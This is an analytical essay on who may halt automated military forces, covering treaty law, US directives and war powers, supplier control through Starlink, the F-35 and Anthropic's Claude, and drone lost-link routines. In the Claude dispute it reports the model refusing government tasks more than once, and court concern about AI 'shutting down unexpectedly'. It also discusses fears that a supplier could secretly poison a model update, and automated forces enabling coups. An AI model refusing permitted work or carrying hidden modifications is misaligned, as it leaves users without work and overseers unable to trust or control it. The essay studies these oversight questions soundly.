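Existing law requires soldiers to call off some attacks, and several governments have committed to weapons that people can switch off. Almost none of these laws and commitments specify who may stop an entire force.

### The legal duty to call off an attack

Article 57(2)(b) of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that extends the Geneva Conventions, requires attackers to cancel or suspend an attack once "it becomes apparent" that the target is not military or has special protection, as hospitals do. They must also stop if they can expect the harm to civilians to be excessive compared with the military advantage.

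More than 170 states have joined the protocol. The United States, Israel, Iran and Türkiye have not, but the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) considers the duty part of customary law, which binds every state. The article doesn't specify who must act. The ICRC's commentary applies the duty mainly to those carrying out the attack, because they are most likely to see that something is wrong. A drone operator who notices children beside the target therefore has a legal duty to break off the attack, but that duty gives the operator no authority over a neighbouring unit making the same mistake.

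Other parts of Article 57 require constant care to spare civilians and every feasible effort to verify targets. They make it hard to defend a literal reading of "becomes apparent", under which the duty would never arise if nobody watched the weapon, and a commander could escape it by switching off the video. But the law doesn't demand the impossible; artillery, for example, is lawful even though nobody can recall a shell.

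A shell lands within a minute or two, while a drone may search for targets for hours as conditions on the ground change. The International Committee of the Red Cross recommends restricting the time, area and types of target in advance, and also keeping a person able to intervene and deactivate the weapon. If intervention is impossible, the limits must be so tight that the attack is unlikely to become unlawful before it ends.

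Lawyers also disagree about what counts as one attack. In the earlier example of the twelve drones and the refugees, if the whole search is one attack, the officer must suspend all of it unless she can keep the drones away from the refugees. If each dive is a separate attack, the duty applies to each dive, and she may not be able to see them. The broader reading seems better for automated forces, because the search is the last thing a person decided on.

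### Directive 3000.09 and its overdue rewrite

US policy makes part of this duty a design requirement. The Department of Defense directive requires enough testing to give confidence that a weapon will complete its attacks within the time, area and other limits its commander intended. A weapon that cannot do so must "terminate the engagement or obtain additional operator input before continuing the engagement".

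If a commander allows a drone to attack along a road for 30 minutes and it is still chasing a truck when the time runs out, it must break off the attack or request permission to continue. A drone that has lost its radio link cannot request permission, so it must break off. The rule does not prevent a drone from attacking the wrong truck ten minutes in, and the directive does not apply to mines.

The directive requires three senior officials to approve most autonomous weapons before development and again before the military fields them. It does not create a matching office to halt them afterwards, so that job falls to the ordinary chain of command.

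On 5 June 2026 President Donald Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and then review it every year, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's summary, *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026). The deadline passed on 3 September, and no new version had appeared publicly by early December, so the 2023 text is still the latest available. The memorandum is also meant to keep suppliers from switching off military AI.

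In a letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) objected to the rush to field automated weapons and warned that weaker safeguards could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths. He added that an adversary might trick a hastily fielded weapon into causing such an incident so that an ally would restrict US use of its bases or airspace.

In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a June 2026 news report, a Pentagon official replied to such worries by saying that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop". The directive does not require this, since it also permits autonomous weapons. Michael Horowitz, who worked on the 2023 revision as a Pentagon official, was less concerned than Gallego because he trusts the military to want reliable weapons. The military's interest in reliability is a good reason to expect accurate weapons,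 but a weaker reason to expect weapons that stop on command, because a halt function adds cost and can fail in ways that lose battles.

### What the Senate, NATO and the UN would require

A law would be harder to weaken than a directive, because the Pentagon can rewrite a directive by itself. The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the annual defence bill on 10 June 2026. According to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the draft would require autonomous weapons to have methods for "intervention or termination", fail-safe mechanisms that allow manual control, and enough monitoring data for the people in charge. The weapons would also have to keep records of how they selected targets.

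"Fail-safe" has an unusual meaning in that list, because a weapon that hands control to a person after a fault is safe only if the person is there and the communications link works. The draft would also set up a register of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses, which could provide the first systematic figures on failed and false halts. But the Pentagon's operational test office, which would have to check the weapons, faced a proposed budget cut of two-thirds.

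The bill had not reached the Senate floor by mid-June, according to NOTUS. Provisions in a committee draft have no legal force until both chambers pass the same text and it becomes law, and they often change before then.

NATO's members adopted six principles for military AI in 2021. The governability principle calls for the ability to disengage or deactivate systems that show unintended behaviour, and the Pentagon's AI principles are almost identical. This wording covers a drone that malfunctions, but it does not clearly cover the drones above the refugees, which were behaving as their designers intended, or a force that keeps fighting after a truce because nobody has told it to stop.

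The UN talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose 128 parties decide by consensus. A group of government experts spent 2024 to 2026 drafting possible rules. The group's draft of 18 December 2025, *Rolling text* (GGE on LAWS, 2025), provides that states "should" ensure that autonomous weapons can be deactivated in a timely manner "and/or" destroy, deactivate or neutralise themselves. Because of the "and/or", a state could field a drone that nobody can reach and still comply, provided the drone eventually disarms itself. The draft also calls for a responsible chain of command, but it does not specify which level should be able to stop what.

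Human Rights Watch (2026) urged the experts to ensure that the chair's later revision kept the ability to deactivate or neutralise a weapon. The experts adopted their final report by consensus on 4 September 2026.

The report's definition of an autonomous weapon complicates any duty to provide an off switch. The definition covers any "combination" of weapons and technological components "operating together" that can find and attack a target without human intervention. EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), a legal analysis, points out that in a network of sensors, computers and launchers, the combination may change from one attack to the next. This makes it unclear which part must have the switch. Switching off one launcher would still let the targeting software use another, but switching off the software might also disable air defences.

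The definition may also leave out some weapons that need a halt authority. According to an automatic United Nations transcript, the chair stated for the record that a "specific group of targets" means one that military personnel have themselves identified, such as a particular formation. This apparently excludes the swarm sent after scattered tanks in the earlier example.

At the same session, Türkiye stated that the text creates no new legal obligations and does not require constant direct human control.

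In November the convention's review conference had to decide how to follow up on the experts' work. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the experts will draft an instrument in 2027 and 2028, and that states will decide only afterwards whether it should be binding. Campaigners counted 98 states that supported or were open to negotiating binding rules, but the United States and Russia opposed a mandate to negotiate them.

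Løvold, who is openly critical of the outcome, reports in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026) that delegates were still weakening the text at half past three on the final morning, when they replaced "negotiate" with "elaborate" and removed a reference to prohibitions. A binding international duty to build in a halt function is therefore unlikely before 2029.

### Five possible holders of a force-wide halt

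None of these texts names an office that could stop everything. The institutions that might hold this power differ greatly in how fast they could act and in how they might misuse it.

| Holder | Speed | Knowledge | Legitimacy | Likely abuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Field commander | Seconds to minutes | Good on the fighting, poor on diplomacy | Delegated by superiors | Fights on to win or to hide a mistake |
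| Head of government | Minutes, if reachable | Good on diplomacy, second-hand on each attack | High if elected | Never halts a force that serves them personally |
| Legislature | Hours at best, usually weeks | Broad, but with few operational details | High | Votes on party lines or avoids voting |
| Court | Hours at best, usually months | Evidence from both sides, little military expertise | High on law, low on strategy | Judges favour whoever appointed them |
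| Independent officer | Seconds to minutes, if on watch | As good as the data feed | Depends on the law creating the post | Takes a bribe, or halts too readily |

A field commander is well placed to halt a local operation but a poor choice for halting a whole country's automated forces, because no single regional commander sees all of them. The head of the planned US Autonomous Warfare Command might have the technical means to stop every drone that shares its software, though other commanders would presumably direct the fighting. According to Vincent, the Pentagon planned to confer with Congress about the new command's powers by 31 December 2026. Those talks would be an obvious place to discuss who may halt these units.

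Heads of government have stopped attacks at the last moment. In June 2019 President Trump called off a strike on Iran, by his own account ten minutes before it was due, after hearing that about 150 people might die. He could stop it that quickly because officers were waiting for his order. The case also shows that leaders can learn important facts late, since the estimate of deaths apparently reached him only at the very end.

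The greater problem is that a head of government is also the person best placed to misuse an automated force. A president who sends drones against political opponents will not order them to stop. If only the head of government can order a stop, that power protects against malfunctions and mistakes, but not against deliberate misuse by the person who holds it.

Courts can in principle restrain a leader. In July 1973 a federal judge in Brooklyn ordered an end to the US bombing of Cambodia because Congress had not authorised it. An appeals court suspended the order. Justice William Douglas of the Supreme Court reinstated it on 4 August, but the other justices consulted by telephone and overruled him within hours. The bombing continued throughout. American courts have usually declined to hear such cases, reasoning that Congress and the president should settle them.

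A court would be more useful for enforcing a halt than for starting one. Judges are badly placed to decide whether a swarm is attacking the wrong people, but they can decide whether a law required an officer to order a halt and whether the officer did so.

The independent officer would be a wartime version of the range safety officer. Of the five, only this officer would be both fast and separate from those running the war. But a leader who could dismiss the officer at will could quickly make the post worthless, and if nobody could dismiss the officer, one unelected person could disarm the country during a battle. In the United States, a law letting the officer overrule the president in combat would also face serious constitutional objections, because the Constitution makes the president commander in chief.

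A reasonable compromise would let the officer order only short pauses of offensive weapons. The officer would have to report each pause to the legislature immediately, and only a vote of the legislature could remove the officer.

### The War Powers Resolution

The most developed attempt to give a legislature stop authority is the War Powers Resolution, which the US Congress passed in 1973 over President Richard Nixon's veto. It works in stages:

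1. The president must report to Congress within 48 hours of sending forces into hostilities.
2. Sixty days after that report is due, or after the president submits it if that is earlier, the president must end the operation unless Congress has authorised it or extended the deadline.
3. The president can take up to 30 more days if the troops need them to withdraw safely.
4. At any time, Congress can order the forces out by concurrent resolution, which needs a simple majority in each chamber and does not go to the president.

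The last step was the real power to order a halt, but the Supreme Court probably invalidated it ten years later. In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), the Court considered a law that let one chamber of Congress overturn a decision to suspend a deportation. It held that an act of Congress that changes people's legal rights or duties must pass both chambers and then go to the president to sign or veto. A concurrent resolution does not go to the president. The Court has never ruled on the War Powers Resolution itself, but most lawyers assume that the removal power is invalid for the same reason.

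Congress now uses joint resolutions instead, which the president can veto. If every member votes, 51 senators and 218 representatives could have ended a war under the original design, but overriding a veto takes 67 senators and 290 representatives. A president who wants to keep fighting therefore needs the support of only 34 senators.

In 2020, after a US drone killed the Iranian general Qassem Soleimani, the Senate voted 55 to 45 and the House 227 to 186 to bar further hostilities against Iran without congressional authorisation. President Trump vetoed the resolution, and the Senate's attempt to override the veto failed with 49 votes, short of the two-thirds required.

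The war with Iran that began on 28 February 2026 tested the War Powers Resolution again. In the first week of March, both chambers of Congress voted down resolutions to end the war. The 48-hour report was due on 2 March, so the 60-day limit ran out on 1 May at the latest. By comparison, the AI model Claude reportedly helped orchestrate 1,000 attacks in the first 24 hours, according to NOTUS. US forces also hit a girls' school in the early days of the war, reportedly because of outdated data. A legislature that takes weeks to act can end a war, but it is too slow to prevent that kind of mistake.

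Using automated forces may not trigger the War Powers Resolution's 60-day limit. The resolution applies when the president sends "United States Armed Forces" into "hostilities", a term it does not define. In 2011 the Obama administration kept bombing Libya after the 60 days had passed, arguing that the operation did not amount to hostilities, partly because American troops faced little danger. The Trump administration made a similar argument in November 2025 about its strikes on suspected drug boats, which it said came largely from drones launched too far away for the boats to hit back. This argument becomes stronger as a country risks fewer soldiers, and a fully automated force might risk none. Congress could make the limit apply to such forces by defining hostilities by the force used instead of the danger to American troops.

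Congress can also cut off funding. This requires a law, but opponents can attach the ban to spending that the president wants. The bombing of Cambodia ended on 15 August 1973 because Congress had barred funds for it after that date. Such a ban works slowly against weapons that the military has already bought, fuelled and armed.

Legislatures under some other constitutions do not have these weaknesses. Germany's parliament must approve armed deployments abroad and can withdraw its consent, and the government has no veto.

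South Korea's president declared martial law late on 3 December 2024 and sent troops to the National Assembly. The constitution requires the president to lift martial law if a majority of the Assembly's members demands it. About two and a half hours after the declaration, the 190 of 300 members who had got into the building voted unanimously to end martial law. The troops withdrew, and the president lifted it before dawn.

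The South Korean vote succeeded partly because the soldiers were reluctant. Some moved slowly, and a commander later testified that he had not carried out an order to drag members out. Armed robots at the doors would not have hesitated or responded to the vote by leaving. For a vote to stop an automated force, the people who control the halt channel must have a legal duty to send the order once the legislature certifies the result, and they must be somewhere the president's forces cannot easily reach.

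### Spreading control to prevent a coup

A would-be dictator has traditionally needed thousands of soldiers to cooperate. An automated force removes that need if one person commands it. Some researchers therefore want governments to spread control of military AI so widely that nobody can seize power with it.

One objection to divided control is that it could paralyse a country's defence, as the late air support at Srebrenica suggests. An enemy who expects such delays may also be more willing to attack.

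How serious this is depends on how a country divides control. Suppose five officers share control of a force, and each has a 70% chance of responding within two minutes during a surprise attack.

| Arrangement | Response within two minutes |
|---|---|
| All five must agree | 17% chance that the force responds |
| Any three must agree | 84% chance that the force responds |
| Each controls a fifth of the force | 70% of the force responds on average, and the chance that none of it does is 0.2% |

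Giving each officer a separate part of the force avoids most of the paralysis, although five parts will coordinate less well than one. It also makes a national coup harder, since a plotter would have to recruit several officers or defeat their units. But coups usually depend on seizing a few buildings in the capital, and a fifth of the force may be enough to do that. Units near the capital are therefore the best candidates for joint control. Any attack on targets inside the country could require the consent of several officials, while air defence crews stay free to shoot at incoming missiles.

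Separate commands offer little protection if all five parts of the force run on the same software and accept the same master codes, because whoever controls the codes could take over every unit without recruiting any officers.

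## Halt power held by suppliers and allies

An automated force may run on one company's software, communicate through another's satellites and find its targets with an ally's intelligence. Each of these providers can stop all or part of the force by withholding what it supplies. In the terms Lewis and Tertrais use for nuclear launches, such a provider has the ability to stop the force but not the authority.

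### Four kinds of outside control

| Kind | What the supplier does | When the force feels it |
|---|---|---|
| Remote off-switch | Sends a command that disables the equipment | Within seconds |
| Refusal of service | Stops providing a satellite link, intelligence or computing power | Within minutes or hours |
| Withheld updates or parts | Stops sending new software, data about threats or spares | After weeks, months or years |
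| Contractual limit | Forbids certain uses in the terms of sale | Only if someone obeys or enforces it |

Only the off-switch works like an ordinary halt order, because the weapon receives a command to stop and carries it out. If a company cuts a satellite link instead, a drone programmed to continue its mission when it loses contact will keep attacking.

A contractual limit has no physical effect. If the customer ignores it, the supplier has to find out and then go to court or use one of the other three methods.

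### Starlink in Ukraine

Ukraine's army has relied on Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, since the first weeks of the Russian invasion in 2022. Units use it to pass on targets and steer drones.

In September 2022 Ukraine sent sea drones carrying explosives towards the Russian fleet at Sevastopol, in occupied Crimea, but they lost their connection on the way. Walter Isaacson's 2023 biography of Elon Musk, SpaceX's chief executive, first said Musk had ordered engineers to switch off coverage near the coast. Musk said coverage there had never been active, and that he had refused an emergency request to activate it because SpaceX would then have been complicit in a major act of war. Isaacson corrected his account to match.

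Both sides therefore agree that Musk refused to provide a service, but not that he withdrew one. Either way, the limit of the company's coverage stopped the drone attack, which the Ukrainians had apparently planned without knowing where that limit was.

The other reported case is more serious and still disputed. In July 2025 Reuters, citing three people familiar with the order, reported that Musk had told staff to cut coverage in parts of southern and eastern Ukraine in late September 2022, during a Ukrainian counteroffensive. Troops reportedly lost contact with each other, surveillance drones lost their connection, and an attempt to surround the town of Beryslav stalled. SpaceX called the report inaccurate.

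In February 2023 SpaceX's president, Gwynne Shotwell, publicly acknowledged a narrower limit. She said the company had taken steps to stop Ukraine from using Starlink to control attack drones, because it had never meant the service to be a weapon. A few months later the Pentagon confirmed it was buying Starlink service for Ukraine. The purchase presumably made the company less likely to cut off service suddenly, but it made Ukraine more dependent on the US government.

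### The intelligence pause of March 2025

The United States stopped sharing intelligence with Ukraine in March 2025. It had already suspended military aid, a few days after President Trump and President Volodymyr Zelensky argued in front of cameras at the White House. CIA director John Ratcliffe confirmed the intelligence halt on 5 March. The satellite company Maxar also suspended Ukraine's access to images it supplied through a US government programme. The United States resumed sharing intelligence on 11 March, when Ukraine accepted its proposal for a 30-day ceasefire.

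The military effect is harder to establish. Ukraine used American data to aim some of its long-range rockets and get early warning of attacks, but reports differ on how much of the warning data stopped. At about the same time, Russian troops retook most of the ground Ukraine held in Russia's Kursk region. Ukraine's position there had been worsening for weeks, so the pause may have hastened the retreat without causing it.

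This halt was meant to put pressure on Ukraine's government, and no particular attack had gone wrong. It was also less selective than a commander's halt, because withholding intelligence can weaken air defence as well as attacks, while a commander can stop attacks and leave air defence running.

### Does the F-35 have a kill switch?

The pause made some European governments nervous about the F-35, an American fighter jet that many of them have bought. An employee of the German defence company Hensoldt told the newspaper Bild that a "kill switch" in the jet was more than a rumour, but nobody has published evidence of one. The Pentagon office that runs the F-35 programme replied that no such switch exists, and Belgium's chief of defence said that the jet is not a remote-controlled aircraft.

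However, the dependence on American support is well documented. Most foreign users rely on laboratories in the United States for the data files that tell the jet how to recognise enemy radars, and on an American-run logistics system and a shared pool of spare parts. The United States also expelled Türkiye from the programme in 2019 for buying a Russian air defence system, and never delivered the F-35s Türkiye had ordered.

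Withholding spare parts grounds a fleet slowly. Suppose an air force has 40 jets and no stock of spares, and each month 5% of the jets still flying break down and need a foreign part. About 22 jets (40 × 0.95¹²) would still fly after a year, and about 12 after two years. Iran lost American support for its F-14 fighters after the 1979 revolution, but kept some of them flying for decades with smuggled and home-made parts.

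A supplier who wants to stop a particular attack therefore gains nothing by withholding spare parts. Withholding software updates may work faster against an automated force, because the enemy keeps changing its camouflage and jamming, and targeting software without updates will make more and more mistakes. This is dangerous because the weapons can keep firing as their targeting gets worse.

### Anthropic's two contract limits

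The fullest public argument about a supplier's halt power concerns Claude, an AI model made by the American company Anthropic. US defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the early history, most of which neither side disputes.

Anthropic's terms for military users allowed work such as offensive cyber operations but prohibited "mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare". Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing these limits and could not see what the military asked Claude to do.

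In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to replace its restrictions with permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept these two. It argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous warfare, given the possible consequences of a mistake.

Two episodes made the Pentagon suspect that Anthropic wanted a say in operations. Emil Michael, the Pentagon under secretary who handled the negotiations, said that Anthropic had offered exceptions to its limits at a December 2025 meeting, but that officials would have to call the company in real time to get one. An Anthropic executive later questioned a contractor about Claude's use in a military operation. Press reports in the court record identify the operation as the January raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply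 Label* (2026), a news blog's account of the later appeal. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Pentagon that the company had no objection to that use, and Michael identified nothing that Anthropic had done to stop it.

A duty to telephone a company before an attack would have given the company a veto, at least over the prohibited uses. The executive's question did not amount to a veto, but an officer who relies on the software could reasonably wonder what might follow it.

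### The supply-chain designation

On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept the new terms. If it refused, he would declare it a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without restrictions. Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products, giving those that depended on them up to six months to do so, and Hegseth accused the company of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military".

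Hegseth made the formal designation on 3 March under two laws. In a supporting memo, Michael warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations".

Anthropic replied that it had no means of doing this. In an April filing, summarised in Axios' *Anthropic*, a short news report, the company said that once the Pentagon deploys a model, Anthropic has no view of it, no technical control over it and no "kill switch". Its evidence to the California court explained why:

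- The Pentagon or its contractor receives a finished copy of the model, which does not change by itself.
- Anthropic cannot reach that copy to alter it or shut it down.
- An update means training a whole new model, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers test before they let it replace the old one.

The government did not contradict this evidence. A week after telling the court that Anthropic might shut Claude off during an operation, Michael filed a second statement that discussed only the risk in future updates. Government lawyers later wrote that real-time access was "not DoW's true concern". They argued instead that Anthropic might secretly "poison" a new version.

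The order to remove Claude also gives some idea of how much the Pentagon depended on it, since the Pentagon's technology chief allowed 180 days for removing Anthropic's products. If Anthropic had been able to switch Claude off overnight, some units might have gone months without a full replacement.

### Two courts, two laws

Judge Rita Lin of the California court struck down one designation on 27 August. It was based on a law about the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a system. Lin held that the law refers to covert acts, and that openly insisting on contract terms is not one. She also found that the government had violated Anthropic's right to free speech by punishing it for its public criticism. The Pentagon remained free to buy AI from other companies.

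The other designation rested on a 2018 law, and only the federal appeals court in Washington can review designations under that law. The court upheld it by two votes to one on 25 September 2026 in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority, read the 2018 law more broadly. Bot Mutiny reports that the law covers the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product to deny its function, and that the majority held this requires no bad motive because the test "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

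The majority responded to the lack of a kill switch by saying that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour when it trains each new version, and that the Pentagon cannot keep using old versions "trapped in amber". Stanciuc's *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (2026) reports that Claude had refused tasks from government users more than once. The best-known case involved the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the commercial model instead of the government one. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes Katsas on the danger of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing operations to fail.

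A refusal of this kind doesn't fit any of the four kinds of control in the table. The company trained the model months earlier to decline certain requests, and nobody there decides to stop anything on the day. If a planning program refused a legitimate order during a battle, the result would be a false halt.

Testing is the natural protection against such false halts, and the two courts gave it different weight. Lin noted that the Pentagon already tests each new model on its intended tasks, and that the government offered no evidence that the tests were inadequate. But tests cover only the situations testers think of. At the hearing in May, Judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. That worry is sound, but it applies to every supplier of such models, and the government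 conceded in California that Anthropic's technology is no riskier than any other model of its kind.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that "manipulate" appears in the 2018 law alongside words such as "sabotage" and so must also mean something deceptive. She thought the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" that the government dislikes. She warned that any company that replaced Anthropic would have to accept the defense secretary's demands or risk the same label.

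Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The case was still open in mid-November. Morse expected the court to grant the rehearing because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026). Until the court does so, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems.

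### Memorandum 11

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), signed on 5 June while the courts were still considering the case, requires national security agencies to ensure that "no commercial entity or adversary possesses the capability" to block, switch off or weaken an AI system that American personnel rely on in their missions. The memorandum, which also ordered the rewrite of Directive 3000.09, bars suppliers from materially modifying such a system without the government's knowledge and approval.

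The rule concerns what a supplier is able to do, so a company with an off-switch breaks it even if the company never uses the switch. It is less clear on the other kinds of control:

- **Refusal of service.** The rule covers a company that runs the model on its own computers and can cut the connection. It applies only to AI systems, so a satellite network like Starlink falls outside it unless it counts as part of one.
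- **Withheld updates.** Nothing in the memorandum obliges a company to keep improving its product. Agencies are to cancel contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the policy, but that is no threat to a company that wants to leave.
- **Contractual limits.** The memorandum does not mention them. A limit that exists only on paper does not obviously give anyone the "capability" to prevent use, although many readers assume that the rule is aimed at Anthropic's.

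Agency heads can grant exceptions for up to a year. The memorandum also directs agencies to bring in models from several suppliers. This may protect them better than any clause, because losing one model does less harm to a force that can switch to another.

### Should a supplier be able to stop a force?

There is a good case for the rule against off-switches. In *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right* (Nguyen and Horowitz), Vinh Nguyen, a former chief AI officer of the National Security Agency, points out that the government depends on technology it neither built nor owns. Hackers or disloyal employees could also steal access to a company's off-switch. And a company would lack the information to use the switch well. Anthropic, for example, cannot see the military's requests to Claude, so it could not tell an unlawful attack from a lawful one, or know whether troops would die if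 the software stopped.

Supplier control also raises a problem of legitimacy, because voters can remove a president but have no say over a company's executives. Thayer (2026) criticises Lin's decision in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* and objects to the uncertainty created when a supplier of essential software "reserves control over lawful military uses". The Starlink case supports this concern because, even if Musk's own account is right, one businessman decided whether an allied country could carry out a naval attack.

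Critics reply that the rule removes one of the few checks from outside the chain of command. If a president turned an automated force on political opponents, the officers running it might obey, and a company that could switch it off might be the last obstacle. The memorandum leaves commanders and agency heads responsible for lawful use. Michael Horowitz, the former Pentagon official, says in the same article that such a system works only if the people enforcing it respect institutional checks and balances. In *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), the privacy group EPIC accuses the memorandum of paying "lip service" to constitutional rights.

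The danger raised in this objection is real, but the company is a weaker safeguard than the objection implies. A government willing to attack its opponents could threaten the company's executives or seize its computers, and Hegseth had already raised the possibility of compelling Anthropic by law. A company may also have its own reasons to side with the president. The independent officer with power over short pauses would be a better check, because the officer would see the operation and answer to the legislature.

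The objection to punishing a company for limits it states openly is much stronger. A supplier who says before signing that its product is not fit for autonomous weapons interrupts no operation and gives the military time to buy something else. It may also be right about its own product. This check on the military is weak, since Hegseth told Anthropic that he had many other suppliers, but it does little harm. A government that labels such a company a security risk encourages other suppliers to hide their doubts.

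Contracts could reflect this distinction by forbidding a supplier to disable a system in service, while letting the supplier decline uses in advance and leave after a notice period long enough for the buyer to replace it. Anthropic had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier, and the government settled on six months for the change.

Allies have less bargaining power than the United States. European F-35 buyers want much the same assurance from the United States that it now demands from its AI suppliers, but they cannot cancel the contract and buy an equivalent aircraft elsewhere. They can stockpile spares, learn to write the threat data themselves and avoid relying on one country for everything. For automated weapons, they can also insist on running a copy of the software on their own computers, as the Pentagon does with Claude.

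## What armed systems do when they lose contact

A weapon can lose contact with its operators because a supplier cuts off service, hills block the signal or an enemy jams it. Engineers call this a lost link. No halt order can reach the weapon until contact returns, so its default behaviour determines whether it keeps attacking.

### Six default behaviours

| Default | What it needs on board | Who is in danger | What an enemy gains by cutting the link |
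|---|---|---|---|
| Hold position | Fuel to wait and a way to know where it is | People below, once the fuel runs out | A delay, and an easy target |
| Return to base | A stored route and working navigation | People and aircraft along the route | The weapon leaves the battle |
| Land at once | Automatic landing and a suitable site | People at the site, and whoever finds the explosives | Perhaps an intact weapon |
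| Destroy itself | A destruct charge and a reliable timer | People under the debris | The weapon is gone for the price of a radio signal |
| Finish the approved attack | Stored coordinates, or a camera that can follow the target | Civilians who arrive after the approval | Very little |
| Continue searching | Software that finds and identifies targets | Anyone in the area who resembles a target | Very little |

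Holding, returning, landing and self-destructing are fail-safe, because no attack follows the loss of contact. Finishing an approved attack and continuing to search for targets are both fail-deadly, but only the approved attack has a target that a person chose.

Designers often combine these behaviours. When a drone from the American company Skydio loses contact, it tries to reconnect until a timer runs out, then starts its return. While the timer runs, it hovers if a pilot was steering by hand, but continues any automatic task it was carrying out. An armed drone with the same rule would continue an automated attack until the timer ran out.

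### How a lost-link routine works

A timer delays the response to lost contact because radio links often drop out for a moment. The Shadow, a US military surveillance drone, waits 15 seconds, according to *RQ-7B Adverse Procedures*. It then flies straight to a holding point, no higher than 2,000 feet above the ground, and circles. If the link has not returned after an hour, the drone stops its engine and opens a parachute.

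A timer can set how long an armed system waits after losing contact before it halts by default. A short timer causes false halts whenever the signal drops briefly, while a long one lets the system keep attacking for longer if a halt order fails to reach it. If a group of drones attacks every 10 seconds, a two-minute timer allows 12 more attacks before the default halt begins.

The Reaper, a much larger armed drone, stores an "emergency mission", a list of points to fly through, each with an altitude. The U.S. Air Force's *Abbreviated Aircraft Accident Investigation* of a 2017 crash explains what triggers it. The crew steers the aircraft over an uplink and sees what it is doing over a downlink. Only the loss of the uplink starts the emergency mission. If only the downlink fails, the aircraft still follows the crew's commands, but they can't see what it is doing, so they switch off their own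 transmitter to start the emergency mission.

A commander could also use switching off the transmitter as a crude halt order for an automated force. An enemy could not block this order because it requires no signal. But it works only if the weapons' stored routine for lost contact is to stop.

On 6 May 2017, a Reaper was coming in to land at an airfield in US Central Command's region. The landing crew had just taken over from the mission crew.

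1. The landing crew tried to send the aircraft a new emergency mission, but it never arrived. The only sign that a transmission had taken place was a message that appeared for a moment on one screen.
2. Another Reaper on the ground, transmitting at high power, drowned out the downlink.
3. The landing crew switched off the uplink, as the procedure required.
4. The aircraft began the previous crew's emergency mission. That crew had not deleted the points it had already passed, so the route led far back into the mission area.
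5. The first points on the route also kept the downlink transmitters off. The landing crew had already shut down the satellite modem, so the mission crew could not take over either.

The Reaper flew away with its landing gear down until it ran out of fuel and crashed, two hours and 13 minutes after the downlink failed. Nobody was hurt. The manufacturer found no malfunction in the aircraft, which had followed its instructions.

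Altitude settings go out of date in the same way. The US National Transportation Safety Board examined the border agency's Predator Bs, close relatives of the Reaper, after one crashed within 100 yards of a house in Arizona in 2006. Its *Safety Recommendation* (2007) describes a pilot who entered a lost-link altitude at take-off and did not raise it when the aircraft reached an area that needed a higher one. Flying higher would also have made the link easier to regain, because fewer obstacles would have blocked the signal.

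The Predator B could not land without a control link, so it would fly a stored loop until it ran out of fuel and crashed somewhere along it. The NTSB found that planners had given too little thought to keeping these loops away from towns, and it asked for routes that end at a safe place to crash.

### When the routine fails

On 2 August 2010 the US Navy lost contact with a Fire Scout, an uncrewed helicopter, about 75 minutes into a test flight from Patuxent River in Maryland. The helicopter should have returned to base, but it flew about 20 nautical miles the wrong way and entered the restricted airspace around Washington, FlightGlobal reported. The Navy blamed a software anomaly. Operators regained control by switching to another ground station. The helicopter was then about 40 miles from the capital, according to the Navy's account in NBC4 Washington's *Rogue Navy Aircraft Entered Restricted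 Air Space*.

On 13 September 2009, controllers lost contact with an armed Reaper on a combat mission over Afghanistan, and it headed for the border with Tajikistan. Repeated attempts to regain control failed, so the Air Force sent an F-15E fighter, which knocked out the Reaper's engine with a missile. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *F-15E Helped Bring Down Errant MQ-9*, a controller then regained the link at the last minute and steered the drone into a remote mountainside.

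A fighter jet can stop an armed drone without relying on the drone's electronics. This worked because there was only one drone, it was flying a steady course, and the fighter had time to reach it. An air force could not stop a swarm of small drones this way.

An aircraft that loses contact can return to base only if it can still fly. A Global Hawk lost all its links over Afghanistan in August 2011, flew on for a while and then fell from 51,000 feet. Investigators could not establish a clear cause, but Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Questions Remain over Cause of Global Hawk Crash* reports that a loose connector had cut power to some of the flight controls. Returning to base by default is meant to keep weapons out of the wrong hands, but a Predator carrying a Hellfire missile crashed instead of returning after it lost contact in April 2009, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force officials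 release MQ-1 accident report* (2009).

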